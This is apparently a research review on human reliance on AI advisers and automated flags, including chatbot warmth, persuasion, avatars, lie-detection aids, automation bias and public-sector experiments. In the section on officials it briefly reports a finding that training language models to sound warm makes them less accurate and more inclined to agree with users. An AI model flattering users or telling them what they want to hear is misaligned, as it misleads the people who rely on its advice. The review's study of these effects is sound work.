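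Research on political persuasion shows why it matters to compare personalised answers with untailored ones. *Personalized to Persuade* describes a team that identified personalisation as the most effective strategy in its chatbot conversations, but found no significant benefit when it added a group who got untailored answers. A study of 77,000 people also found personalisation ineffective. Another experiment found that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had people's personal details, so tailoring may help in some settings, although a system can change many minds without it.

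### Who checks the answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, the same team (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers each participant saw were meant to be wrong. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and the rest got a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

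Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers was largely a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers made a detectable difference to whether people checked, but they opened websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also nearly twice as high (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than worse at noticing its mistakes. This is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant when the team analysed all the answers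 together. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used the warm version did not get detectably fewer questions right, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside websites. Pyae's survey had found practically no link between trust and checking, but it relied on people's reports of their own habits, whereas Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did. However, they asked about trust in chatbots after the task, by which time anyone who had checked carefully had seen the chatbot fail several times. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, as well as trust reducing checking.

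Trust made people more likely to agree with the chatbot both when it was right and when it was wrong. The benefit and the harm cancelled out, so there was no detectable link between trust and overall accuracy. Opening more websites was not associated with more correct answers either. People who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. An agency that counted how often its staff opened the supporting documents would therefore learn little about how well they weighed those documents.

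### Advisers that share the user's conclusions or reasons

An adviser can agree with someone's conclusion without sharing their reasons. To separate these two kinds of agreement, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

Suppose a participant cares more about other people than about achievement, and must choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The adviser that matches both her conclusion and her reasons recommends the party because attending shows care. The adviser that matches only her conclusion also recommends the party, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The adviser that matches only her reasons tells her to stay at home, since caring for a friend also means not overextending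 oneself.

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared their reasons but not their conclusion, in 31% the one that shared both, and in 29% the one that shared only their conclusion. The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative view that starts from what they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do, so some participants may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with its conclusion.

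The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies first. Participants also turned down all three advisers more often when choosing one to act for them (38% of choices) than when choosing one to consult (12%). The tasks were the same in both cases and included screening job applicants. These choices were hypothetical, but they show that people can want an adviser's opinion without wanting it to make the decision.

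People seem to think better of a system that agrees with them. In an experiment by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with a chatbot. The researchers made the chatbot argue for or against it and gave the chatbot an outgoing or a reserved personality. Participants rated chatbots that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality had little or no such effect, and introverts rated the reserved chatbot as less trustworthy.

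The two findings are compatible, since someone may rate an agreeable adviser highly and still want to hear the other side before deciding. The preference for agreement is the more worrying finding for officials. If a system learned a caseworker's views and fitted its recommendations to them, she might trust it more while its advice became less informative. If it agreed with her whatever the facts, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of one, in the terms used earlier for flags. Such a system would also encourage selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

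### Adding a face and a voice

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that an adviser with a face and a voice changed people's choices more than a typed chatbot did. They asked 576 people in the United States to choose between a product with less packaging and a conventional one in four categories, such as soap and snacks. Most participants then talked about sustainability with an AI for at least five minutes, and everyone chose again. The closest comparison was between a typed chatbot and an unnamed woman on the screen who spoke aloud. Both had the same facts and parallel instructions.

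After adjustment for earlier choices and personal characteristics, people who talked with the avatar picked 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than those who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra choice in ten. The typed chatbot did no better than no conversation. Choices did not differ significantly between people who talked with the unnamed woman and those who talked with avatars resembling Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or a beluga whale.

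The effect was narrow, as none of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and nobody had to buy the products they chose. The avatar added a face, a synthetic voice and spoken conversation together, so any of these could be responsible. *Whale You Go Green?* cites an earlier study in which an embodied agent strengthened people's sense that someone was present but did not reliably get them to choose healthier snacks. Studies cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found small gains from video over text in political messaging.

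There is less evidence on the effects of resemblance to the user. *Future You* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked with a simulation of themselves 30 years older. Some typed to it, some heard it in a clone of their own voice, and some saw their aged face speak. A fourth group saw and heard a neutral face and voice. Ratings of trust and persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Even the typed version displayed the aged portrait, and the conversations were about the participants' lives rather than a decision. Sounding like the user may even make people rely on a system less. *Personalized to Persuade* cites a study in which this happened with a language model that used the participants' own social group's way of speaking.

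To isolate the effect of an avatar's face, researchers would have to keep the voice and words the same. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that animates an avatar from the sound of a commercial voice assistant, so experimenters can show or hide the face without changing the assistant's answers.

### Why more trust need not mean more reliance

Reliance depends on the decider's own evidence and the consequences of a mistake, as well as on trust, so a change in the adviser's manner could raise trust while barely changing decisions. In the fitted model from the flood-barrier experiment, one extra point of competent trust on the seven-point scale corresponds to a rise of roughly seven percentage points in the chance that someone who first approved the budget would go on to reject it. The four versions of the chatbot differed by at most 0.3 points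 on that scale, which would change only about two decisions in a hundred even if trust were the cause of reliance. Yes-or-no decisions also don't show smaller changes of mind, since someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 70 to 62 may still approve their budget.

Personal traits can also affect trust and reliance in opposite ways. In the same experiment, people who said they were more familiar with AI rated the assistant lower on competent trust but were more likely to follow it. Agreeable people trusted it more but followed it less. Frequent chatbot users trusted it more but were no more likely to follow it. If officials behaved similarly, managers who relied on a staff survey about trust could misjudge which staff were most likely to follow an assistant's advice.

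Lowering trust does not reliably reduce reliance either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 of a standard deviation, but their reliance did not change detectably, though a study this small could have missed a modest change. Managers who saw only the trust ratings might conclude that staff had become more careful.

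Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found that how credible people considered an adviser did not correspond to how much the adviser changed their choices. The Thunberg avatar had the largest estimated effect on choices, and its perceived credibility explained almost none of that effect.

### From lay participants to officials

None of these experiments is known to have varied personalisation with officials making the decisions. The flood-barrier experiment used a fictional case so that participants would have no prior knowledge or opinions. A border officer may have interviewed thousands of applicants, can question the applicant directly, and may have to justify her decision. Her experience could protect her from a persuasive chatbot, but a long queue could leave her less time to check its advice than a paid volunteer has at home. The percentages of participants who switched or agreed in these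 experiments therefore cannot serve as estimates for a border post.

The tablet at Nogales shows the officer a colour without an argument for it, so the experiments on persuasive conversation have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to a caseworker who can ask a chatbot why it recommends refusing a claim. But most of the evidence comes from single short sessions, whereas a caseworker might use the same assistant every day and learn where it tends to fail.

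The possibility most likely to carry over seems to be that a plain, untailored system can change many decisions. Users need not particularly like the system if its arguments sound reasonable and they cannot easily test them. An agency that removed the emojis and personal references from its assistant would therefore have little reason to think it had dealt with over-reliance.

The flood-barrier and fact-checking experiments changed only how the prepared advice was delivered, not its substance, so they could not show whether training a model to be friendly also makes its advice worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user. A caseworker with such an assistant could receive worse advice even if its friendliness had no effect on her judgement.

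## Experiments on judging honesty with a machine's verdict in hand

An officer who gets a score from an avatar interviewer must decide how far to let it change her mind about the traveller. The people in the following experiments had a simpler task. They read a statement or watched a recording, saw a program's verdict on it, and said whether the person was lying. Nobody talked to an avatar, so the evidence bears only on how officials treat a recommendation.

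In the published experiments, people's responses to the program range from ignoring it completely to following it almost nine times in ten. The range is much narrower after accounting for what the same people would have said without the program.

### When the program contradicts a professional

In *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010) gave a decision aid to students and law enforcement professionals, who watched recorded interviews in which some people told high-stakes lies. The study tested the theory of technology dominance, which concerns how users' knowledge affects their use of an expert program. Novices know too little to question the program's advice and tend to let it decide. Because experienced users can tell when the advice makes sense, the theory predicts that a sophisticated aid helps them most.

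The students relied on the aid more than the professionals did, but the professionals gained no more from it, and the two groups used it in much the same way. Both became more accurate with the aid, though they frequently discounted its recommendations. When a recommendation contradicted their judgment, the professionals often did not open the explanation.

Rejecting an aid's advice can be good judgement only if the professional has read the reasons for it, because otherwise they cannot tell whether this is one of the times when the aid is right. Rejecting advice without reading the reasons resembles the weak form of automation bias, except that the unread evidence would have challenged the professional's own opinion instead of the machine's.

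Novices may be more willing to consult a program because they doubt themselves more often. *User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection* describes a prototype that examined people's movements and language. Novices turned to it mostly when they were unsure. They judged better with it and would have done even better if they had followed it more.

Professionals have their reputations to defend as well as their opinions. According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as capable, so evidence that they are bad at something important makes them defensive. If they first think about another part of their lives where they feel secure, the evidence threatens them less and they can consider it more fairly. Psychologists often prompt this by asking people to write about a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the task.

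In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) tested such an affirmation on 134 members of the American Polygraph Association and 44 experts from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Each expert judged whether someone was being deceptive, and an expert system immediately contradicted the judgement. Affirmation made the experts more objective towards the system but not more accurate.

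The change in objectivity suggests that the experts had felt threatened, as Elkins and colleagues conclude. It is less clear why accuracy did not improve. The experts may have had a higher opinion of the system without changing their verdicts, much as trust and reliance diverged in the chatbot experiments. Or they may have deferred to the system more often without benefit, since deferring helps only if the system is right more often than the expert when the two disagree.

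### Letting users supply some of the evidence

Designers might try to win acceptance of a recommendation by giving users a part in producing it. Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, found that this increased acceptance but made people no better at spotting lies.

An earlier conference paper, *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment* (2009), details how the team showed 167 business students the same ten recorded interviews with people who might have cheated. One version of the aid analysed the interviewee's language. In another, the student entered impressions, such as how anxious or plausible the interviewee seemed, and the aid calculated a recommendation from them. A third combined the two, and some students had no aid.

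Students without an aid judged honesty correctly 51.7% of the time. The language analysis was correct for six of the ten interviews, and students who used it were correct 55.1% of the time. Recommendations based only on students' impressions were correct 48.1% of the time, and students who received them were correct 47.7% of the time. Recommendations that combined the two were the most accurate, at 62.4%, but students who used them did no better than those who had the language analysis alone.

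Students nevertheless accepted the recommendation more often when they had contributed to it. Jensen and colleagues call this potentially dangerous, because people were accepting advice that did not improve their judgement. In their pilot tests, participants first made up their minds about the interviewee and then adjusted their impressions to match, which may explain the higher acceptance. When an aid bases its recommendation on such impressions, users who accept it are partly agreeing with their own earlier opinion.

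### Free to overrule

Most people tend to believe what they hear. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains this truth bias as a sensible habit. Lying is fairly rare in ordinary life, so people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. The habit makes them less accurate in a laboratory where half of the statements are lies.

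Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people could improve on a program's verdicts. They collected 1,640 true and false descriptions of people's plans for the coming week, and trained a program on 80% of them to recognise lies from the kinds of words used. They asked 586 people to rate statements not used in training on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive).

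Some participants got no advice, and their slider started in the middle. For others it started at the program's score, and they could move it freely. A third group also started at the program's score but could move the slider only ten points either way. The researchers hoped people would notice what a word count misses, such as a traveller planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, where it does not run.

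| Who judged | Correct overall | Lies recognised | True statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the program did almost exactly as well as people who had never seen its score. They overturned 114 of its 215 correct verdicts and corrected 51 of its 95 mistakes. Their verdicts matched the program's 47% of the time, about as often as expected if they had judged independently. The score therefore seems to have had hardly any effect on which statements they called lies, even though it set the slider's starting position.

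Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the damage to truth bias, but a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. The AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen true statement, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

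The AUC fell from the program's 0.75 to 0.49, so people lost the program's ability to tell lies from truths, as well as leaning towards belief. If they had only shifted each of the program's scores by the same amount towards "truthful", they would have called fewer statements lies, but the order of the statements, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed the same.

The researchers also noticed that people with full freedom moved lies almost twice as far towards the truthful end as they moved true statements. The program had already placed the lies nearer the deceptive end, so anyone who ignored its score and gave similar answers to everything would have moved the lies further. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show a special reluctance to condemn liars. The same arithmetic matters for a later experiment on confident accusations.

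Limiting people's adjustments to ten points preserved most of the program's accuracy, mainly because they could change little. They still tended to believe the statements, so they recognised more true statements and fewer lies than the program did. They also did not help where the program was unsure, which is where one might most want a second opinion.

### Asking for the verdict

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who ignore a verdict they didn't ask for might still follow one they want. Participants either got a program's verdict automatically or had to request it.

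First, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a possible £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. Another 2,040 people then each judged one statement and earned 50p for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

The researchers divided the readers into four equal groups. One group received no advice. In the forced condition, readers always received the program's verdict, and in the choice condition, they could buy it for 5p. Readers in the last group could also ask to buy the verdict, but the researchers withheld it and refunded them, to see whether people who ask are more suspicious to begin with.

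The table gives the main results. The two middle columns are calculated here from the published accusation rates and the share of accusations that were correct.

| Condition | All statements called lies | Lies called lies | True statements called lies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Forced | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Choice | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
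| Program alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Without advice, readers made less than half as many accusations as there were lies, and their accusations were no more accurate than guesses. With the forced verdict, they caught more than twice the share of lies, while false accusations hardly changed. False accusations were higher in the choice condition, but the difference (31% versus 24%) could be due to chance.

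Readers in the forced condition agreed with 87% of the program's "truth" verdicts and only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. Readers without advice called 81% of statements true, so a "truth" verdict raised that share by only about six percentage points, whereas a "lie" verdict raised the share called lies by about 21 points, from 19% to 40%. Although readers agreed with "lie" verdicts less often, those verdicts changed their judgements more, partly because the share of statements called lies started low and could rise further.

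In the choice condition, 31% of readers bought the verdict, and they usually followed it, making an accusation in 85% of cases after "lie" and 6% after "truth". Those who did not buy it made accusations about 20% of the time, like the readers without advice. Among readers whose request the researchers blocked, 28% made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who had not asked. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so the experiment gives no clear evidence that suspicious people are more likely to ask for the verdict.

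These figures may explain the result in the forced condition. If 31% of its readers would have bought the verdict and followed it as the buyers did, and the other 69% ignored it, the expected accusation rate after a "lie" verdict would be 0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 40%, which matches the observed rate. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation for the overall accusation rate and conclude that people who would not have asked for the verdict disregarded it completely.

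If officials behaved like this, an agency could easily misread a 40% agreement rate in its records as a sign that all its officers were weighing the flags with care, when about a third were obeying them and the rest were not looking at them. A traveller's treatment would then depend heavily on which officer was on duty. The experiment cannot show whether individuals are this consistent, since each reader judged only one statement.

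There is only weak evidence that people buy a verdict so that they can blame the machine for an accusation. Readers who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to buy one. Readers bought verdicts more often if they thought the program was better than the average person or better than themselves. Paying for advice may commit people to using it, and an experiment with a free verdict could test that.

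### Do people reject confident accusations?

Officers will often see a program's confidence score as well as its verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, concluded that people depart further from a program's verdict when its confidence is higher, especially if the verdict is that someone is lying. If this is true, guards at a border agency that added confidence scores might ignore the strongest warnings.

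The researchers analysed the answers of 373 people who each judged ten accounts of experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Each account came with a possible motive for lying, such as getting more money from an insurer. The AI was fictitious. The researchers chose its verdicts so that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and they told participants how accurate it was. Its verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (confident lie) to +50 (confident truth), and participants answered on a matching slider that started at zero.

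The slider creates a problem for the conclusion. Suppose a participant always answers zero because she has no idea. Her answer is five points away from a score of −5 and 45 points away from a score of −45, so she seems to reject the more confident verdict more strongly, although she has ignored both. Anyone whose answers stay closer to the middle than the program's will produce the same pattern to some extent.

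It is possible to separate this effect from a real reluctance to accuse. Suppose that a participant's answer equals a constant lean towards truth, *t*, plus a fraction *w* of the program's score. When the program's confidence is *c*, the departure from its score is:

- after a "lie" verdict (score −*c*): *t* + (1 − *w*)*c*
- after a "truth" verdict (score +*c*): *t* − (1 − *w*)*c*

The average of the two departures is *t*, because the part that depends on confidence cancels out. In the published data, this average is between about 5 and 8 points at every level of confidence for both models. People leaned towards truth, but no further when the program was more confident.

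The participants' answers show this more directly. The averages below are approximate because they were calculated for this report by adding the published departures to the midpoint of each score range.

| Strength of the program's score | 54% model says "lie" | 54% model says "truth" | 89% model says "lie" | 89% model says "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | +1 | +11 | +3 | +13 |
| About 15 | +1 | +15 | −3 | +19 |
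| About 25 | −3 | +14 | −10 | +21 |
| About 35 | −7 | +22 | −9 | +26 |
| About 45 | −6 | +22 | −19 | +30 |

With the 89% model, the average answer moved from slightly truthful (+3) after the least confident accusations to clearly deceptive (−19) after the most confident. People were more willing to accuse when the program was more confident, though their answers shifted less than its confidence did. Part of the original claim still holds, because the strongest accusations moved the average answer 19 points from the middle, while equally strong "truth" verdicts moved it 30.

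Loconte and colleagues also found that the size of the departures, regardless of direction, grew with confidence only for accusations. The same lean towards truth can produce this, because leaning towards truth and staying near the middle both move the answer away from the verdict after an accusation, but partly cancel out after a "truth" verdict.

The result closest to rejection in the table is that participants' answers to the 54% model's accusations stopped changing between the two highest levels of confidence. Ignoring that model would have done little harm, since its accuracy was barely better than chance. The researchers had also assigned confidence at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be correct than low-confidence ones. Ignoring confidence would therefore not have made participants less accurate, although it would with most real systems.

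People would have done considerably better by following the better model more closely. Their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. With the weaker model, they reached 0.57 against its 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. As in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, a constant bias towards judging statements truthful could not have lowered the AUC, so something else must explain the lower score. Participants may have mixed in their own poor guesses, or used the slider so differently from one another that their ratings were not comparable when pooled.

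An AUC also does not measure the percentage of correct verdicts, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 does not mean that people reversed 14% of the model's verdicts. Rearranging scores on the same side of the midpoint can lower the AUC without reversing any verdict.

Overconfidence seems to have contributed. On average, even participants with the 89% model rated themselves slightly above it. Across both models, participants who rated themselves higher departed more from the model's scores (a correlation of 0.34). They had no financial incentive to be accurate, which may have made it easier to keep overrating themselves.

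### Seeing the flag first

Advice may have less influence once people have formed an opinion. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested this with clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of the show, two contestants each secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. If both split, they share the money, but if only one steals, that contestant takes all of it. Nearly everyone promises to split, and 46% then steal.

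In a preliminary experiment, viewers guessed the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used contestants' faces, voices, words, age and sex, along with the size of the prize, was correct 65.6% of the time. In the main experiment, 597 viewers watched 20 clips, and the researchers showed some of them the algorithm's prediction for four clips as a flag. Three of the four flags were correct, but viewers did not know how accurate the algorithm was. Some saw a flag before watching the clip, and others saw it after watching but before answering.

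For clips that could carry a "very likely to steal" flag, viewers who saw no flags estimated the chance of stealing at 43.7%. The estimate was 64.7% among those who saw the flag before the clip and 52.5% among those who saw it afterwards. For contestants whom the algorithm rated very unlikely to steal, the estimates were 37.4% without a flag, 26.7% with the flag first and 36.3% with the flag afterwards. Accusatory flags moved people more than reassuring ones, as they did in the forced condition of von Schenk and colleagues' experiment.

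Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A viewer who has just read "very likely to steal" may see a nervous smile as a sign of guilt. Most viewers who saw the flag afterwards said they had relied on their own opinion. Both groups thought the algorithm was about equally accurate, but those who saw the flag afterwards had more confidence in themselves.

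Seeing the flag first helped viewers here because the flags were usually right. For contestants flagged as likely to steal, viewers' accuracy rose from 40.7% to 60.9% when the flag came first, but only to 46.9% when it came afterwards. The researchers recommend showing flags early so that people use good advice. But an early flag, like the colours at Nogales, can also shape what an officer notices when the flag is wrong, which is a problem for an agency that wants her to check the machine.

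Timing might also explain some of the other disagreements. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy classify Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment as one where people saw the verdict after the evidence. That is debatable, because the slider appeared beneath the statement and a participant could have looked at the slider first.

### Expertise, stakes and how common lying is

Expertise may explain less of professionals' resistance than it seems to. Elkins and colleagues' experts had already committed to a judgment when the system contradicted them, and the *Golden Balls* viewers also gave little weight to a late flag, although they had no professional pride to protect. Only Jensen and colleagues (2010) compared professionals and novices directly, and they found that the professionals relied less on the system. To separate pride from timing, researchers would have to show the verdict to some professionals and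 some novices before they answered, and to the rest of each group only afterwards.

Experience gives professionals only weak grounds for overruling an accurate program. Loconte and colleagues review research which found that police officers were not significantly better than other people at detecting lies from demeanour. Professionals do better with methods that test a story against evidence, but a recorded clip or a short statement gives them little chance to use such methods. The experiments may therefore understate what an officer can add when she can ask another question or check a document.

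None of these experiments varied the stakes, so the effect of stakes can only be guessed at. Readers who called a statement a lie in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment knew that they might be taking money from an honest person. A border officer who sends a flagged traveller for further questions need not call anyone a liar, and if she lets a smuggler through, she may have to explain why she ignored the flag. Both would make her more likely to act on the flag than the laboratory participants were. Refusing entry is more serious, and she might hesitate over it as they did.

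Truth bias also has different consequences at a border. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, about half of the statements were lies, and people who overruled the program were right much less often than the program alone. If only one statement in 1,000 had been a lie and everyone had judged as before, the program would have been right about 60% of the time and the people who overruled it about 76%, because they believed more of the true statements. On these figures, they would be right more often than the program whenever fewer than about 24% of statements were lies.

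This would not make them good lie detectors, because they called 25% of lies and 24% of true statements lies, so their accusations carried almost no information. Someone who believed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time but would never catch a liar. To find out whether its officers use flags well, an agency would need to follow up a sample of flagged travellers and check whether lying was more common among those the officers pursued than among those they let go.

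## Experiments with officials and other public professionals

Research on aircraft cockpits contributed much to the worry that officials will defer to machines. Researchers have since run experiments with civil servants, police officers, teachers and benefits staff, and the results seem to conflict. None of the participants dealt with an avatar, so the evidence covers only how people treat a system's recommendation.

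### Automation bias in the cockpit

The best-known evidence for automation bias is the student flight experiment from the opening section, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the automated aid followed 65% of its wrong directives, even though their gauges contradicted them. They missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. In Skitka's report to NASA, only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all of them.

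Students without the aid outperformed those with it only on the events where the aid failed, although Skitka and colleagues left out this qualification in their abstract. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students with it gave about 11 more right responses than the others. On the 12 events where it failed, they made about six more errors. At these rates, if students had relied just as much on a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

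Trained pilots made the same kind of error. On simulated flights, the warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking officials how they would treat a flag may therefore reveal little about what they will do with one.

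Skitka suggested several causes to Aviation Today, including mental laziness and a tendency to treat the computer as an authority. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that people with several things to do at once take their attention off the task that a machine seems to be handling well. This usually does no harm, because the machine is right. When it fails, some people never look at the gauge that would reveal the failure, and others look at it without taking in the reading. The students in the flight experiment were busy, since they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout.

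### An algorithm's score and a consultant's score

If people defer to machines mainly through inattention, those who have one decision to make and all the evidence in one table should seldom follow an automated recommendation that contradicts it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people in the Netherlands such a decision.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so ordinary citizens can face such decisions. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that the scores came from an algorithm and others that they came from consultants. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

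The scores and written assessments always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed assessment, while the teacher with the bad assessment had scored 6 or 8. Following the scores therefore meant dismissing the teacher with the 4.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
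| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About one citizen in nine followed the score, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or to the consultants. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, which they define as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They argue that an experiment without a human adviser cannot show whether people respond to the automation or to professional advice that includes a number.

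That is a good argument, but it makes the test narrower than the cockpit experiments. An official who gave every adviser too much weight would pass it. In this task, people may even have given the scores too little weight. Anyone who believed that the scores were 95% accurate had a strong reason to follow them, yet about 80% of the citizens and 86% of the civil servants dismissed the teacher with the bad written assessment. The results cannot show whether this was good judgement, because the task has no right answer, or how much the scores influenced anyone, because every participant saw them.

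### Advice that fits a stereotype

In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. She had either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. If adherence is selective, people should follow a low score more often when it fits a negative stereotype. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent followed the low score.

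| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens followed the score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is significant on the one-tailed test they had planned (p = 0.04) but not on the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.08).

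Nearly all of the difference between the two teachers also came from people who thought that consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, 23 of 216 followed the score against the Dutch-named teacher and 22 of 189 against the Moroccan-named one. The contrast between consultants and algorithms could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the study does not show that using an algorithm prevents stereotyping. But it offers very little evidence that people adhere selectively to algorithms, which is the claim that matters for automated flags.

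Civil servants, by contrast, followed the score less often against the Moroccan-named teacher than against the Dutch-named one (5.0% compared with 8.3%, p = 0.02). They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms.

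They have some evidence for this. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, this group is too small to rule out a gap as large as the one in the whole sample, and its members may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

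The researchers also consider that civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel with links to the government. They think a real change of attitude is more likely, but I don't see how their data could separate the two, because news of a discrimination scandal would strengthen both. The third study also changed both the participants and the date. Surveying ordinary citizens again in the same weeks could have shown whether the scandal or the profession made the difference.

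The scandal remains a plausible explanation. If it is correct, the civil servants' results reflect a particular moment, and an agency could not count on the same wariness several years later.

### Advice that fits a professional's hunch

Officials also bring opinions from their work. In an online survey for *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers a familiar task, closing off the area around a crime. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a map showed two places where they could go, and a mock AI system recommended one.

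The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car. Some participants saw a recommendation that matched this expectation, and others saw one that contradicted it. In half of the conditions, the recommendation came with a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbers often flee by the motorway.

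Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched what the officers already thought, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.003). The explanations made no detectable difference. Average trust in the contradictory recommendations was still above the midpoint of the scale, at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

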